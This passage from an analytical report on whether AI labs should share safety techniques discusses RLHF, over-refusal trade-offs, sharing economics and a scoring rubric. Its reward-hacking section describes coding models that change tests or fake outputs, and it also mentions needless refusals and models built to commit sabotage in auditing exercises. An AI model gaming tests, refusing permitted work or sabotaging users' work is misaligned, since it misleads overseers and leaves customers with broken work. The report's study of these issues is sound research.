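3. The first model then answered about 31,000 prompts and learned to produce answers with high scores. The training objective was r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)), where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model from step 1. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started.

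Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 is close to testing the same model with and without the safety technique, because the two had the same design. Safety improved, but unevenly. In tasks where the model should use only the text it was given, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased.

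InstructGPT initially did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining text into step 3 of training.

Customer preference changed far more. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A single technique therefore raised preference more than a hundredfold increase in size did, although human preference looks mostly like a consequence of capability in the 2024 correlations.

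OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that training GPT-3 to follow instructions "unlocks" abilities the model already had but that users could hardly reach with prompts. The training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, so it could teach the model little that was new. On this account, the training greatly improved the product while adding little capability. That distinction may not matter to customers, who benefit only from abilities they can reach.

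OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022 and described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. In the same announcement, it said that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, because it will also follow harmful ones. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, came out in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

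### The dispute over RLHF's effects

Some people in AI safety concluded that alignment researchers had helped to start a commercial race. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the research. Christiano wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the approach's deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF partly to encourage others to look for solutions. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Researchers also learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it.

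Christiano thought the spillover from RLHF into general capability did little harm. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered commercially. Holding it back might even have been harmful, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

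A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano answered that the chat interface, free access and a better underlying model mattered more. He argued that most people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that some product would soon have shown them.

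Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. Both acknowledged that all of these numbers are guesses.

Their main disagreement was about how well a chatbot would have sold if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a baseline that had only the supervised training of step 1. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a chatbot would have sold "nearly as well", although a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not by how much. People could prefer one chatbot most of the time and still be willing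 to pay for the other.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users, which seemed to offer a natural experiment. The critic saw the chatbot as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A third participant replied that the chatbot was a poor example of supervised training, since it repeated itself more than older models that were also trained without RLHF.

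On this evidence, the critic was right that RLHF greatly improved the product, and Christiano was right that it added little general ability. How much it sped up AI development is still unclear, because that depends on what other companies would have done. The product gain matters more for separability, because a lab with an equally effective method today would know that it could lose customers by publishing the details, whatever the method did for safety.

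### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high training score without doing the task. Labs often train coding models by running tests on the programs the models write. A model may learn to recognise the tests and supply the expected outputs, or to change the tests so they always pass. Safety researchers worry about this because a model that learns to cheat its supervisors could do so in more dangerous settings.

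Reward hacking can leave customers with programs that don't work, so a method that reduces it also improves the product. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it told developers that the new models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. The two generations differed in many ways, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of any one method, but it shows that Anthropic considered less cheating worth advertising.

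The effect on capability is harder to measure because cheating inflates the scores of the model without the technique. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 coding tests, 15 of them by cheating. After training against reward hacking, it passes 50 and cheats on none. Its score has fallen by 10 points, but it now writes 50 working programs instead of 45. Anyone who looked only at the score would report an alignment tax, even though both ability and product quality had improved. Testers can avoid this mistake by using hidden tests or reading a sample of the programs.

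Chen and colleagues came close to a proper with-and-without test in their automated search for ways to reduce this failure, because they measured both ΔS and ΔC. A lab deciding whether to publish such a method would still need to know ΔP, which could be the largest of the three for a coding product.

### Needless refusals and added cost

Other safeguards make the product worse. A filter requires extra computation, although Anthropic sharply reduced the amount between its first and second generations of constitutional classifiers. Any safeguard that blocks harmful requests may also block some harmless ones, which customers notice.

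The strongest evidence of a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones comes from tests of chat models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. On two of the main benchmarks, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 between resisting harm and answering harmless questions. Desai and colleagues found the same strong inverse relation in a different set of models.

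These are again correlations across models, so they show what developers have usually built, not how much a new technique must reduce capability or product quality. The trade-off also depends on the kind of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained 77% of the variation in the models' safety results, while a single factor explained only 47%. One of the three was strictness about refusals, which was almost unrelated to truthfulness. A developer might therefore be able to make a model more truthful without making it refuse more. When Wang and colleagues added more models to their tests of AI agents, the apparent trade-off disappeared.

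A lab would probably find it harder to give away a method for reducing needless refusals than to give away the original filter, because the filter is mainly an expense and the method makes it tolerable to customers.

A lab loses little by publishing a safeguard that makes its product worse, but other companies have little commercial reason to adopt it. OpenAI warned in 2022 that developers are less likely to use techniques with an alignment tax, meaning those that make models worse at tasks people care about. Other companies would gladly adopt a technique that improves the product, so the lab that owns it may keep it private.

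### Does all useful alignment work improve the product?

One could argue that product-quality spillover is useless as a criterion because all successful alignment work has it. Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend, which is also what customers want. Christiano partly agrees, in that he expects further improvements to RLHF to make AI more useful in practice, but he thinks it would be unwise to avoid such work for that reason. Ren and colleagues describe a related argument, which they call "alignment as AGI", that if people prefer smarter answers, training a model to satisfy them makes it smarter.

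The claim that safety techniques make a product more useful is true of methods like RLHF, which train a model directly on what people prefer. It is less convincing for methods that deal with rare or hidden behaviour. If a model tries to deceive its developer once in 100,000 conversations, removing that behaviour changes almost nothing that a customer would see. The claim is false for a filter that slows the product down and refuses harmless requests, unless "useful" includes benefits to people other than the customer.

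A more persuasive version of the argument is that even an invisible safeguard can increase sales by building trust, since a hospital or bank may buy an AI system only if its safeguards work. This effect is real, but the with-and-without test would miss it because people comparing two answers can't see which system is safer to deploy. To measure it, a lab would have to identify the customers it could serve only with the safeguard.

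Even if every useful technique improved the product a little, the size of the improvement would still matter. RLHF raised the win rate from 50%, the level for two identical models, to 85%. Another technique might raise it to 51%, which a test with 2,400 comparisons could not distinguish from no effect. Improving the product would be a good reason for a lab to withhold the first technique but a very weak reason to withhold the second.

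## How much a shared technique helps rivals

A lab that publishes a safety technique loses business only if its competitors gain something they lacked. This gain is the rival uplift. Spillover, by contrast, concerns the technique's effect on a model, regardless of who owns the model.

Suppose a training method makes any assistant noticeably better to use, but every frontier lab already has a method that works as well. The product-quality spillover is large, but the rival uplift is close to zero. Now suppose only one lab has a monitor that catches rare attempts by an AI agent to sabotage its users' work, and hospitals buy from that lab because of it. Customers wouldn't notice the monitor in ordinary answers, but the lab could lose the hospitals by publishing it.

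### Four questions about a rival

How much a shared technique helps rivals depends on whether they have a substitute, whether they can use the technique, how soon they would find it themselves, and whether whoever shares it profits from being seen as safer. This list is provisional.

A lab can't directly see what substitutes its rivals have for a technique, so it has to guess from their products, their papers and what new employees know. It may easily overestimate how far ahead it is.

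How well a developer can use a shared technique depends on its staff, data and systems. The rivals best equipped to use it are usually the other frontier labs, which can also take the most customers. A university group or small developer may use the technique to make its models much safer without hurting the business of the lab that shared it.

Publication saves a rival only the time it would have needed to find the technique itself. RAND left open how long that is, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough idea. In the model, software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. A rival with the same labour as the publishing developer but a quarter of the computing power would progress 54% as fast, so a technique that took the developer six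 months to find would take the rival about eleven. If AI agents then quadrupled the rival's effective labour, the time would fall to about five months.

The model describes a company's overall progress, so a single method could take much more or less time than the model predicts. Rivals also search faster once they know that something works, so even a bare finding (disclosure level 1) reduces the time they need.

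The value of a safety reputation is the hardest of the four to estimate. It depends on whether customers can tell which lab is safer and whether they will pay for safety.

### Why companies publish research that rivals can read

Companies in many industries publish research even though competitors can use it. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and identifies five incentives. Publishing gives companies access to outside knowledge, helps them attract and keep researchers, supports their patent strategy (for example, by stopping anyone else from patenting an idea), builds their reputation and helps them sell products. Most of the company-level studies covered one country and one industry, often pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals, so the relative strength of these incentives may differ in AI.

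A firm can benefit from publishing research even when rivals read it, through selective revealing, which means publishing some of its knowledge and keeping the rest secret. The firm publishes an idea, outside researchers test and improve it, and the firm combines their improvements with something it has kept private, such as its data or its knowledge of how to fit the idea into a product. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, give the example of IBM, which published a great deal of AI research but kept the key knowledge behind its Watson platform secret.

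Jee and Sohn also tested whether the benefits return to the company that published the research. They followed papers that cited companies' AI publications from 2006 to 2017, and compared the related patents of the original company with those of outsiders. More follow-up papers were associated with more patents for both, but the link was significantly stronger for the original company. The same was true when the follow-up papers stayed close to the original idea. But when a larger share of them came from industry, outsiders gained about as much as the original company.

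These results are correlations, and patents are a poor measure for a lab that relies on trade secrets. The results still suggest that a lab gains more when academics take up its work than when competitors do. Interpretability is a good candidate for sharing because academics can develop the tools on open-weight models, and the lab can then apply them to its own models.

### When one lab's accident hurts the others

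AI labs have another possible reason to share safety work, which is that an accident at one company could damage them all. The economic argument has four premises:

1. Publishing the technique makes a serious accident at a rival less likely.
2. Such an accident would also cost the discloser money, through lost public trust or hasty regulation.
3. Publication brings the discloser other benefits, such as recruits and outside improvements.
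4. Together, these benefits are worth more than the profit the lab loses because rivals have the technique.

Sharing a technique does little to help a rival that already has a substitute, can't use the technique, or has no commercial reason to adopt it, for example because it is a filter that would slow down the rival's product.

The second premise has historical support. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites the nuclear industry's response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American nuclear companies created and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. Each company evidently thought another's mistakes could harm it.

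An accident can also help competitors if customers switch to a company they consider safer. This is more likely after a modest failure, such as an agent deleting a client's files, than after a disaster that makes the public distrust AI in general.

A lab's incentive to share a safety technique depends largely on whether customers and regulators can tell which labs are safer. If they can't, one lab's accident hurts all labs, and no lab can earn much from a reputation for safety, so labs have more reason to share. If they can, a careful lab gains customers from its rivals' accidents and has a selling point that sharing could weaken. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected customers to find the safety of complex AI systems hard to judge. Large business customers can now commission their own tests, so they probably find it easier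 than the public does.

Even if all four premises hold, labs will tend to share too little, because every lab benefits when a rival avoids a disaster, but only the lab that shares gives up its advantage.

### An inequality for sharing

These considerations fit into a simple inequality, which is a working proposal. With one rival, a lab gains by sharing if

a × t × (hL − m) + B > C

where

- a is the probability that the rival puts the technique to use
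- t is the number of months by which publication brings forward that use
- h is the reduction in the rival's monthly risk of a serious accident while it uses the technique
- L is what such an accident would cost the discloser
- m is the profit the discloser loses each month because the rival has the technique, including any loss of its safety reputation
- B is the value of recruits, outside improvements and goodwill
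- C is the cost of writing up and reviewing the work.

The table applies it to two imaginary techniques, each in two situations. All the numbers are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars. A serious accident at the rival would cost the discloser $4 billion, so reducing the monthly risk by 0.05 percentage points is worth $2 million a month.

| | Agent monitor | Same monitor, when it wins customers | Method for reducing needless refusals | Same method, when the rival is close to finding it |
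|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| t (months) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| hL | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| m | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain from sharing | +8.5 | −3.5 | −25.1 | +0.2 |

For the agent monitor, the calculation is 0.5 × 12 × (2 − 1) + 3 − 0.5 = 8.5. The lab gains by sharing it unless customers choose the lab because of it. The lab loses by sharing the refusal method, which improves the product a lot and prevents few accidents, but the loss almost disappears if the rival would find the method in a month anyway.

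The terms a and t multiply both the safety benefit and the commercial loss. If rivals will soon find a method themselves, publishing it causes a smaller commercial loss but also prevents fewer accidents. The second effect weakens the common argument that a lab may as well publish such a method. As t approaches zero, the decision depends only on whether the recruits and goodwill gained by publishing are worth the effort of writing the paper.

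The result can also depend on a number that nobody can measure. In the second case, sharing becomes worthwhile if the monitor cuts the rival's monthly risk by 0.065 percentage points instead of 0.05. A lab could easily find a plausible estimate to justify either decision, so the inequality is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

### Whether other labs reciprocate

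A lab may give up less by sharing if it expects its rivals to share in return. Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, analysed a similar problem. They asked when competing AI companies would keep investing in safety, given that each might get ahead by cutting corners. They named five conditions that make cooperation likelier, which apply to sharing with small changes:

- High trust: the lab expects others to share as well.
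- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if everyone shares.
- Low exposure: a lab that shares alone loses little. (This is a different sense of "exposure" from the one in the definition of separability.)
- Low advantage: a lab gains little by taking others' techniques and keeping its own.
- Shared downside: all of them lose a lot if nobody shares.

In the model, p is the probability that the other company cooperates. A company's payoff is a₁ if both cooperate, b₁ if it cooperates alone, c₁ if only the other does, and d₁ if neither does. It should cooperate if p × a₁ + (1 − p) × b₁ > p × c₁ + (1 − p) × d₁.

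In an invented example, two labs each choose whether to share a technique. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both share and 3 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. A lab then does better on average by sharing if the other is more than 50% likely to share. If it can share in a way that reveals less, so that sharing alone yields 2 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 33%. But if keeping its own work secret while the other shares yields 7 instead of 4, sharing is never worthwhile in a single round, however likely the other lab is to share.

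Labs deal with each other repeatedly, which helps them cooperate because each can reward openness and punish secrecy. Askell and colleagues warn that these repeated dealings can also erode trust. They expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched, since a small advantage then matters more.

One lab's disclosure can prompt a rival to reciprocate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he wrote that labs rarely share such data. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own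 units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). That limited what either company gave away. However, a loss curve is not a safety technique, and labs might be less willing to share a technique that wins customers.

### Safety knowledge as a competitive asset

The best evidence on why organisations hoard safety knowledge comes from self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations during 2023, all of whom worked with data on crashes and near-crashes. Most worked for car manufacturers or specialised self-driving companies, and three had academic affiliations.

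The interviewees agreed that sharing this data would be useful. One said it was wasteful for many companies' test cars to keep collecting the same data in the San Francisco area. They also thought companies could overcome the obstacles people usually cite, such as privacy law and the cost of handling so much data. Some companies already blurred faces to protect privacy. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of incentive, because staff regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their company an edge.

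Much of the data's value came from finding dangerous events in vast amounts of ordinary driving. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. The selected events showed what the company considered dangerous, where its cars failed and how it planned to fix them. One interviewee said that the first company to develop a solution would reach the market first.

One interviewee remarked that "everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage". Many interviewees believed that their own organisation led in some kind of data work, though they conceded that no organisation led in every kind. Some of these beliefs must be right, but companies that keep everything secret can't find out which. Labs that decide what to publish by estimating their own lead may therefore withhold techniques their rivals already have.

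The study was small, and Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, which may have favoured people more willing than usual to talk about their companies' practices. They recorded interviewees' attitudes but did not measure how much business a company would lose by sharing. Self-driving cars are also unusual because passengers are buying safety itself. The comparison is strongest for AI agents, whose customers lose money when the agent makes a mistake, and weaker for a method that prevents deception too rare for customers to notice.

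Sharing can also build a company's reputation for safety. Sandhaus and colleagues mention that Volvo gave up its patent on the modern seat belt so that other manufacturers could use the design, which has reportedly saved millions of lives. Volvo is still known for it. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academic partners, because their companies would get the credit without helping a competitor so directly.

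A completely secret technique does little for a lab's reputation, since customers can't give credit for something they have never heard of. A lab that wants safety to be a selling point has to disclose at least the finding, and preferably let an outside auditor confirm it, but it can keep the details of how the technique works secret.

Future regulation gives labs another reason to keep safety techniques secret. If a government made a safeguard compulsory, a lab that already had it could keep selling while its rivals rushed to build their own. But a lab that publishes early may persuade regulators to base the rule on its method, which would also give it a head start. Regulators may also hesitate to require a safeguard that only one company knows how to build. Once the rule applies to everyone, the safeguard is no longer a selling point, so secrecy helps a lab mainly between when the rule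 is announced and when rivals comply.

### What algorithmic progress does to the value of a method

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Faisal, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

If better methods matter this much, publishing one could help a rival a great deal. A competitor can read a paper in an afternoon, while copying a data centre takes years and billions of dollars. This is a reason to keep methods that raise capability secret, but it doesn't show that safety techniques raise capability.

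According to figures that Faisal reports from the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The gains therefore came largely after pretraining, mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning. Labs also apply many of their safety methods at that stage, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rivals could use a full recipe for such a method to learn how a lab runs the part of training that has recently produced the largest gains, but they would learn much less from a filter that runs outside the model.

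Many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs get larger, which can reduce the value of a disclosed method to most rivals. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures in which one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If a safety method's capability spillover behaves this way, most of the benefit goes to the few labs that train at a similar scale. Rivals also need computing power, which Kaplan still regards as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

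A method may also be worth little without the data behind it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12, while newer recipes improved it by only 3.7. This need not contradict Kaplan, because people often use "algorithmic progress" for every gain that doesn't come from more computing power, including better data. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Their result suggests that a lab that publishes its recipe but keeps its data private may keep much of its advantage.

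Rapid progress also makes secrets go out of date sooner. If a lab replaces its training methods every few months, last year's method may help rivals little, even if it was valuable when new. Waiting six months before publishing could then remove most of the commercial cost, although other developers' models would be less safe in the meantime.

### Private losses and public harm

A lab that shares a safety technique may lose money without the public being worse off. If customers move to a competitor that has just become equally safe, their money goes to that competitor instead.

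In the invented example, the lab loses $25.1 million by publishing its method for reducing needless refusals. If a serious accident would cost society $40 billion in total, ten times what it would cost the lab, the method's small reduction in risk is worth $4 million a month to society, or $24 million after multiplying by a and t. After the $0.5 million cost of writing it up, society gains $23.5 million, even without counting the benefit to the competitor's customers. The calculation leaves out B because a researcher who joins one lab may have left another. A government or charity could make both sides better off by paying the lab to publish.

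Secrecy has some public value, because labs might do less safety research if they could never profit from it. Publication could also harm the public by making every lab's models more capable before anyone knows how to control them. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment was that the information could speed up other developers. Faster rivals would take customers from Anthropic, and they might also leave everyone less time to prepare. An assessor should ask for separate estimates of these two harms.

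Publishing a safety technique can raise the risk of an accident even if the technique works. Robert Trager and co-authors modelled developers who trade safety against performance in a race, and found that making safety easier to achieve can lead them to take more risk. RAND has described the same effect by comparison with drivers who speed up because they have better brakes.

A simpler example than their model, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A developer chooses between a cautious and an ambitious system, and a disaster would cost it 40 units. Its expected payoff is the profit minus 40 times the risk of disaster. A rival then publishes a technique that halves any system's risk of disaster.

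| System | Profit | Risk before | Payoff before | Risk after | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 2% | 9.2 | 1% | 9.6 |
| Ambitious | 14 | 20% | 6.0 | 10% | 10.0 |

Before publication, the developer builds the cautious system and accepts a 2% risk of disaster. After publication, the ambitious system has the higher payoff, so the developer builds that instead and the risk rises to 10%, even though the technique made both systems safer. If a disaster would do 400 units of harm to society, the expected harm rises from 8 to 40, while the developer's payoff rises from 9.2 to 10.

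With these numbers, publishing a technique increases the overall risk only if it removes between 44% and 90% of a system's risk. If it removes less, the developer keeps the cautious system, so everyone is safer. If it removes more, even the ambitious system is safer than the cautious one used to be.

This result assumes that the developer is free to choose a riskier system, would earn more from it and would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. If a regulator limited the risk to 2%, the developer would have to stay with the cautious system, and the published technique would cut its risk to 1%. The example also assumes that the developer knows the risks, but a real one might misjudge them and be reckless or overcautious.

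A shared technique helps rivals most when it lets them deploy systems they would otherwise hold back, as monitors for highly autonomous agents do. A better way to stop a chatbot from giving weapons advice helps them much less, because developers already release chatbots and would gain little by making those chatbots riskier.

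## Combining the criteria to score real techniques

The rubric below, put together for this report, is meant to help a lab turn its judgments on the seven criteria into a decision about sharing a technique. It scores each criterion from 0 (no obstacle to sharing) to 3 (a severe obstacle). Capability spillover and rival uplift have counterparts in Bucknall and colleagues' framework for rival states. The other five criteria, the wording of every score and the scores for real techniques are original and untested.

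| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier weights | Text access to a model is enough | Needs the inside of a model, but an open-weight one will do | Needs the inside of a frontier model | Works only with one lab's weights |
| Scale | Works on small models at low cost | Works on small models with help from a stronger one that anyone can use | Needs the largest open-weight models | Needs frontier-scale training |
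| Proprietary data | Needs no private data beyond what the lab discloses | A substitute works about as well | A substitute works clearly worse | No substitute exists |
| Infrastructure | Runs on ordinary hardware with public software | Needs standard engineering and some practice | Needs large systems that each developer must build | Works only inside the lab's own systems |
| Capability spillover | No gain, or a loss | Makes existing abilities easier to reach, or helps indirectly | Clear gain in general ability | Gain as large as a new model generation |
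| Product-quality spillover | No gain, or a loss | Small gain | Gain that customers notice | Gain that decides which product customers choose |
| Rival uplift | Rivals have an equivalent | Saves rivals weeks | Saves rivals months | Ends a lead of a year or more, or removes a main selling point |

The first four scores apply to an outsider with good open-weight models and an ordinary research budget. Rival uplift concerns the other frontier labs. Every score depends on the disclosure level. As a lab releases more, the first four scores tend to fall and the last three tend to rise.

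### Petri, an automated auditing tool

Five of the six techniques scored below are familiar from earlier sections. The sixth is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses AI models to look for bad behaviour in another AI model. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a user near the start of a manic episode who wants support for a reckless plan. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains what happens next:

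1. An AI model called the auditor plans the scenario. It writes the standing instructions for the model under test (the target), the first user message and descriptions of any tools. The tools are not real, and the auditor invents their results.
2. The target replies. It sees only what the auditor has given it.
3. The auditor reads the reply and continues the conversation. It can also return to an earlier point and try another approach, which the target will not remember.
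4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, with written reasons that cite particular messages. The judge also scores the audit itself, for instance on how realistic the scenario was.

Anthropic released the code and sample scenarios, which counts as disclosure level 4. There are no trained weights to release, because users choose their own auditor and judge. The pilot covered 14 frontier models and 111 scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios.

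Outsiders have reused this material with little more than text access. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started from all 181 scenarios and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The researchers dropped 32 scenarios, some because they triggered content filters or required the auditor to write the start of the target's reply.

### Scores for six techniques

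The scores are as of December 2026. Deliberative alignment is scored as if OpenAI had released its code and training examples, which it has not. The other five techniques are scored at roughly the level of release their developers chose. The first table covers what an outsider would need.

| Technique and disclosure level | Weights | Scale | Data | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), level 3 | 1: needs fine-tuning | 0: worked with 1.3 billion parameters | 1: developers can hire raters | 1: public training methods exist |
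| Deliberative alignment, level 4 (hypothetical) | 1: needs fine-tuning | 0: a rebuilt version worked with 1.5 billion parameters | 0: the examples would be public | 1: needs a training system, but a simple one will do |
| Constitutional classifiers, level 2 and much of 3 | 1: the probe reads activations | 1: a stronger public model can write the examples | 2: Anthropic's collection of attacks is private | 2: must check replies as the model writes them |
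| Sparse autoencoders, level 3 | 1: they read activations | 0: work with 270 million parameters | 1: public text can replace in-house text | 2: a complete set needs petabytes of storage |
| Training on reasons for good conduct, level 2 and much of 3 | 1: needs fine-tuning | 1: needs a capable model to rewrite answers | 1: developers can generate their own examples | 1: undocumented details may matter |
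| Petri, level 4 | 0: text access is enough | 1: needs a strong auditor and judge, which anyone can rent | 1: public material can replace internal material | 1: needs practised human reviewers |

The second table covers what the disclosed version does for a model and for a rival.

| Technique | Capability spillover | Product-quality spillover | Rival uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 1: made existing abilities easier to reach | 3: people preferred the result in 85% of comparisons | 0: every frontier lab has an equivalent |
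| Deliberative alignment | 2: the examples contain a frontier model's reasoning | 1: fewer needless refusals | 2: rivals could train on that reasoning |
| Constitutional classifiers | 0: a filter teaches the model nothing | 0: they add a small cost and a few refusals | 1: saves rivals some tuning |
| Sparse autoencoders | 1: may suggest better designs | 1: can help to fix visible faults | 0: several developers publish their own |
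| Training on reasons | 0: no known gain | 1: agents behave better in rare dilemmas | 1: saves a search for good training data |
| Petri | 0: it only measures | 0: it only measures | 1: saves building a similar tool |

Some of these scores rest on firm evidence, such as the scale score for deliberative alignment, which comes from Wang and colleagues' STAR-1 dataset. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave safe answers 35.8% of the time before training and 90.3% afterwards, while its average reasoning score fell from 44.2 to 43.0.

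The classifiers' data scores 2 because of how extensively Anthropic has attacked its own defences. In tests of the older design alone, hired attackers sent about 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of their two-stage system to catch the vast majority of attacks in the company's internal collection. An outsider can copy that procedure but doesn't have a comparable collection of attacks to run it on.

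For sparse autoencoders, the main obstacle is the computing power and storage needed for a complete set covering every layer. For its first set, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computing power it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For the second, which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes.

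Rival uplift scores 0 because Alibaba's Qwen team has released its own autoencoders for seven models, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). *Qwen-Scope* also shows that an interpretability tool can improve a product. The team used the features during post-training to stop models from slipping into another language or repeating themselves endlessly. It trained the autoencoders on in-house pretraining text, so giving data a score of 1 means assuming that public text would work nearly as well.

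Petri's data score is less certain. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked an AI judge to tell coding audits from real coding sessions. The judge mistook the audit for the real session in 4.6% of comparisons with ordinary audits, and in 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Labs have the best supply of such material, and Anthropic has started some audits from internal sessions of Claude Code, its coding product. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a similar method that starts from public coding sessions. If public sessions turned out to be a much poorer substitute for internal ones, the score should be 2.

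Petri's infrastructure score reflects tacit knowledge. Anyone can download the code and run it on public interfaces, but interpreting its output takes practice. In an exercise with three models built to commit sabotage, Anthropic found that its automated auditing agent caught only one. A person who read some of the transcripts supplied the evidence against the other two.

The spillover scores for training on reasons are the least well supported in the tables, because they rest on judgement rather than a with-and-without test. The technique's scale score also needs qualifying, because the developer needs a well-behaved model as well as a capable one to write the training data. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

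### Three ways of combining the scores

The simplest rule is to add all seven scores. A stricter rule uses only the worst score, because a single severe obstacle can prevent sharing. A third rule scores portability and exposure separately.

Lower scores are better in every column. Under the third rule, the portability score is the worst of the four dependence scores, because outsiders can't use a technique that needs data they can't get, even if they could easily meet its other needs. The exposure score is the rival uplift. The two spillovers help an assessor estimate that uplift, but they don't harm the lab if its rivals already have the same benefit.

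| Technique | Sum (0 to 21) | Worst score | Portability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliberative alignment, level 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Constitutional classifiers | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Training on reasons | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Petri | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RLHF's rank changes the most between rules. It ties for last under addition and is alone in last place when the worst score decides, because it scores 3 for product quality. Under the third rule it comes first, since no other technique beats it on either half. The third rule gives the right result for RLHF today, since every competitor already uses RLHF.

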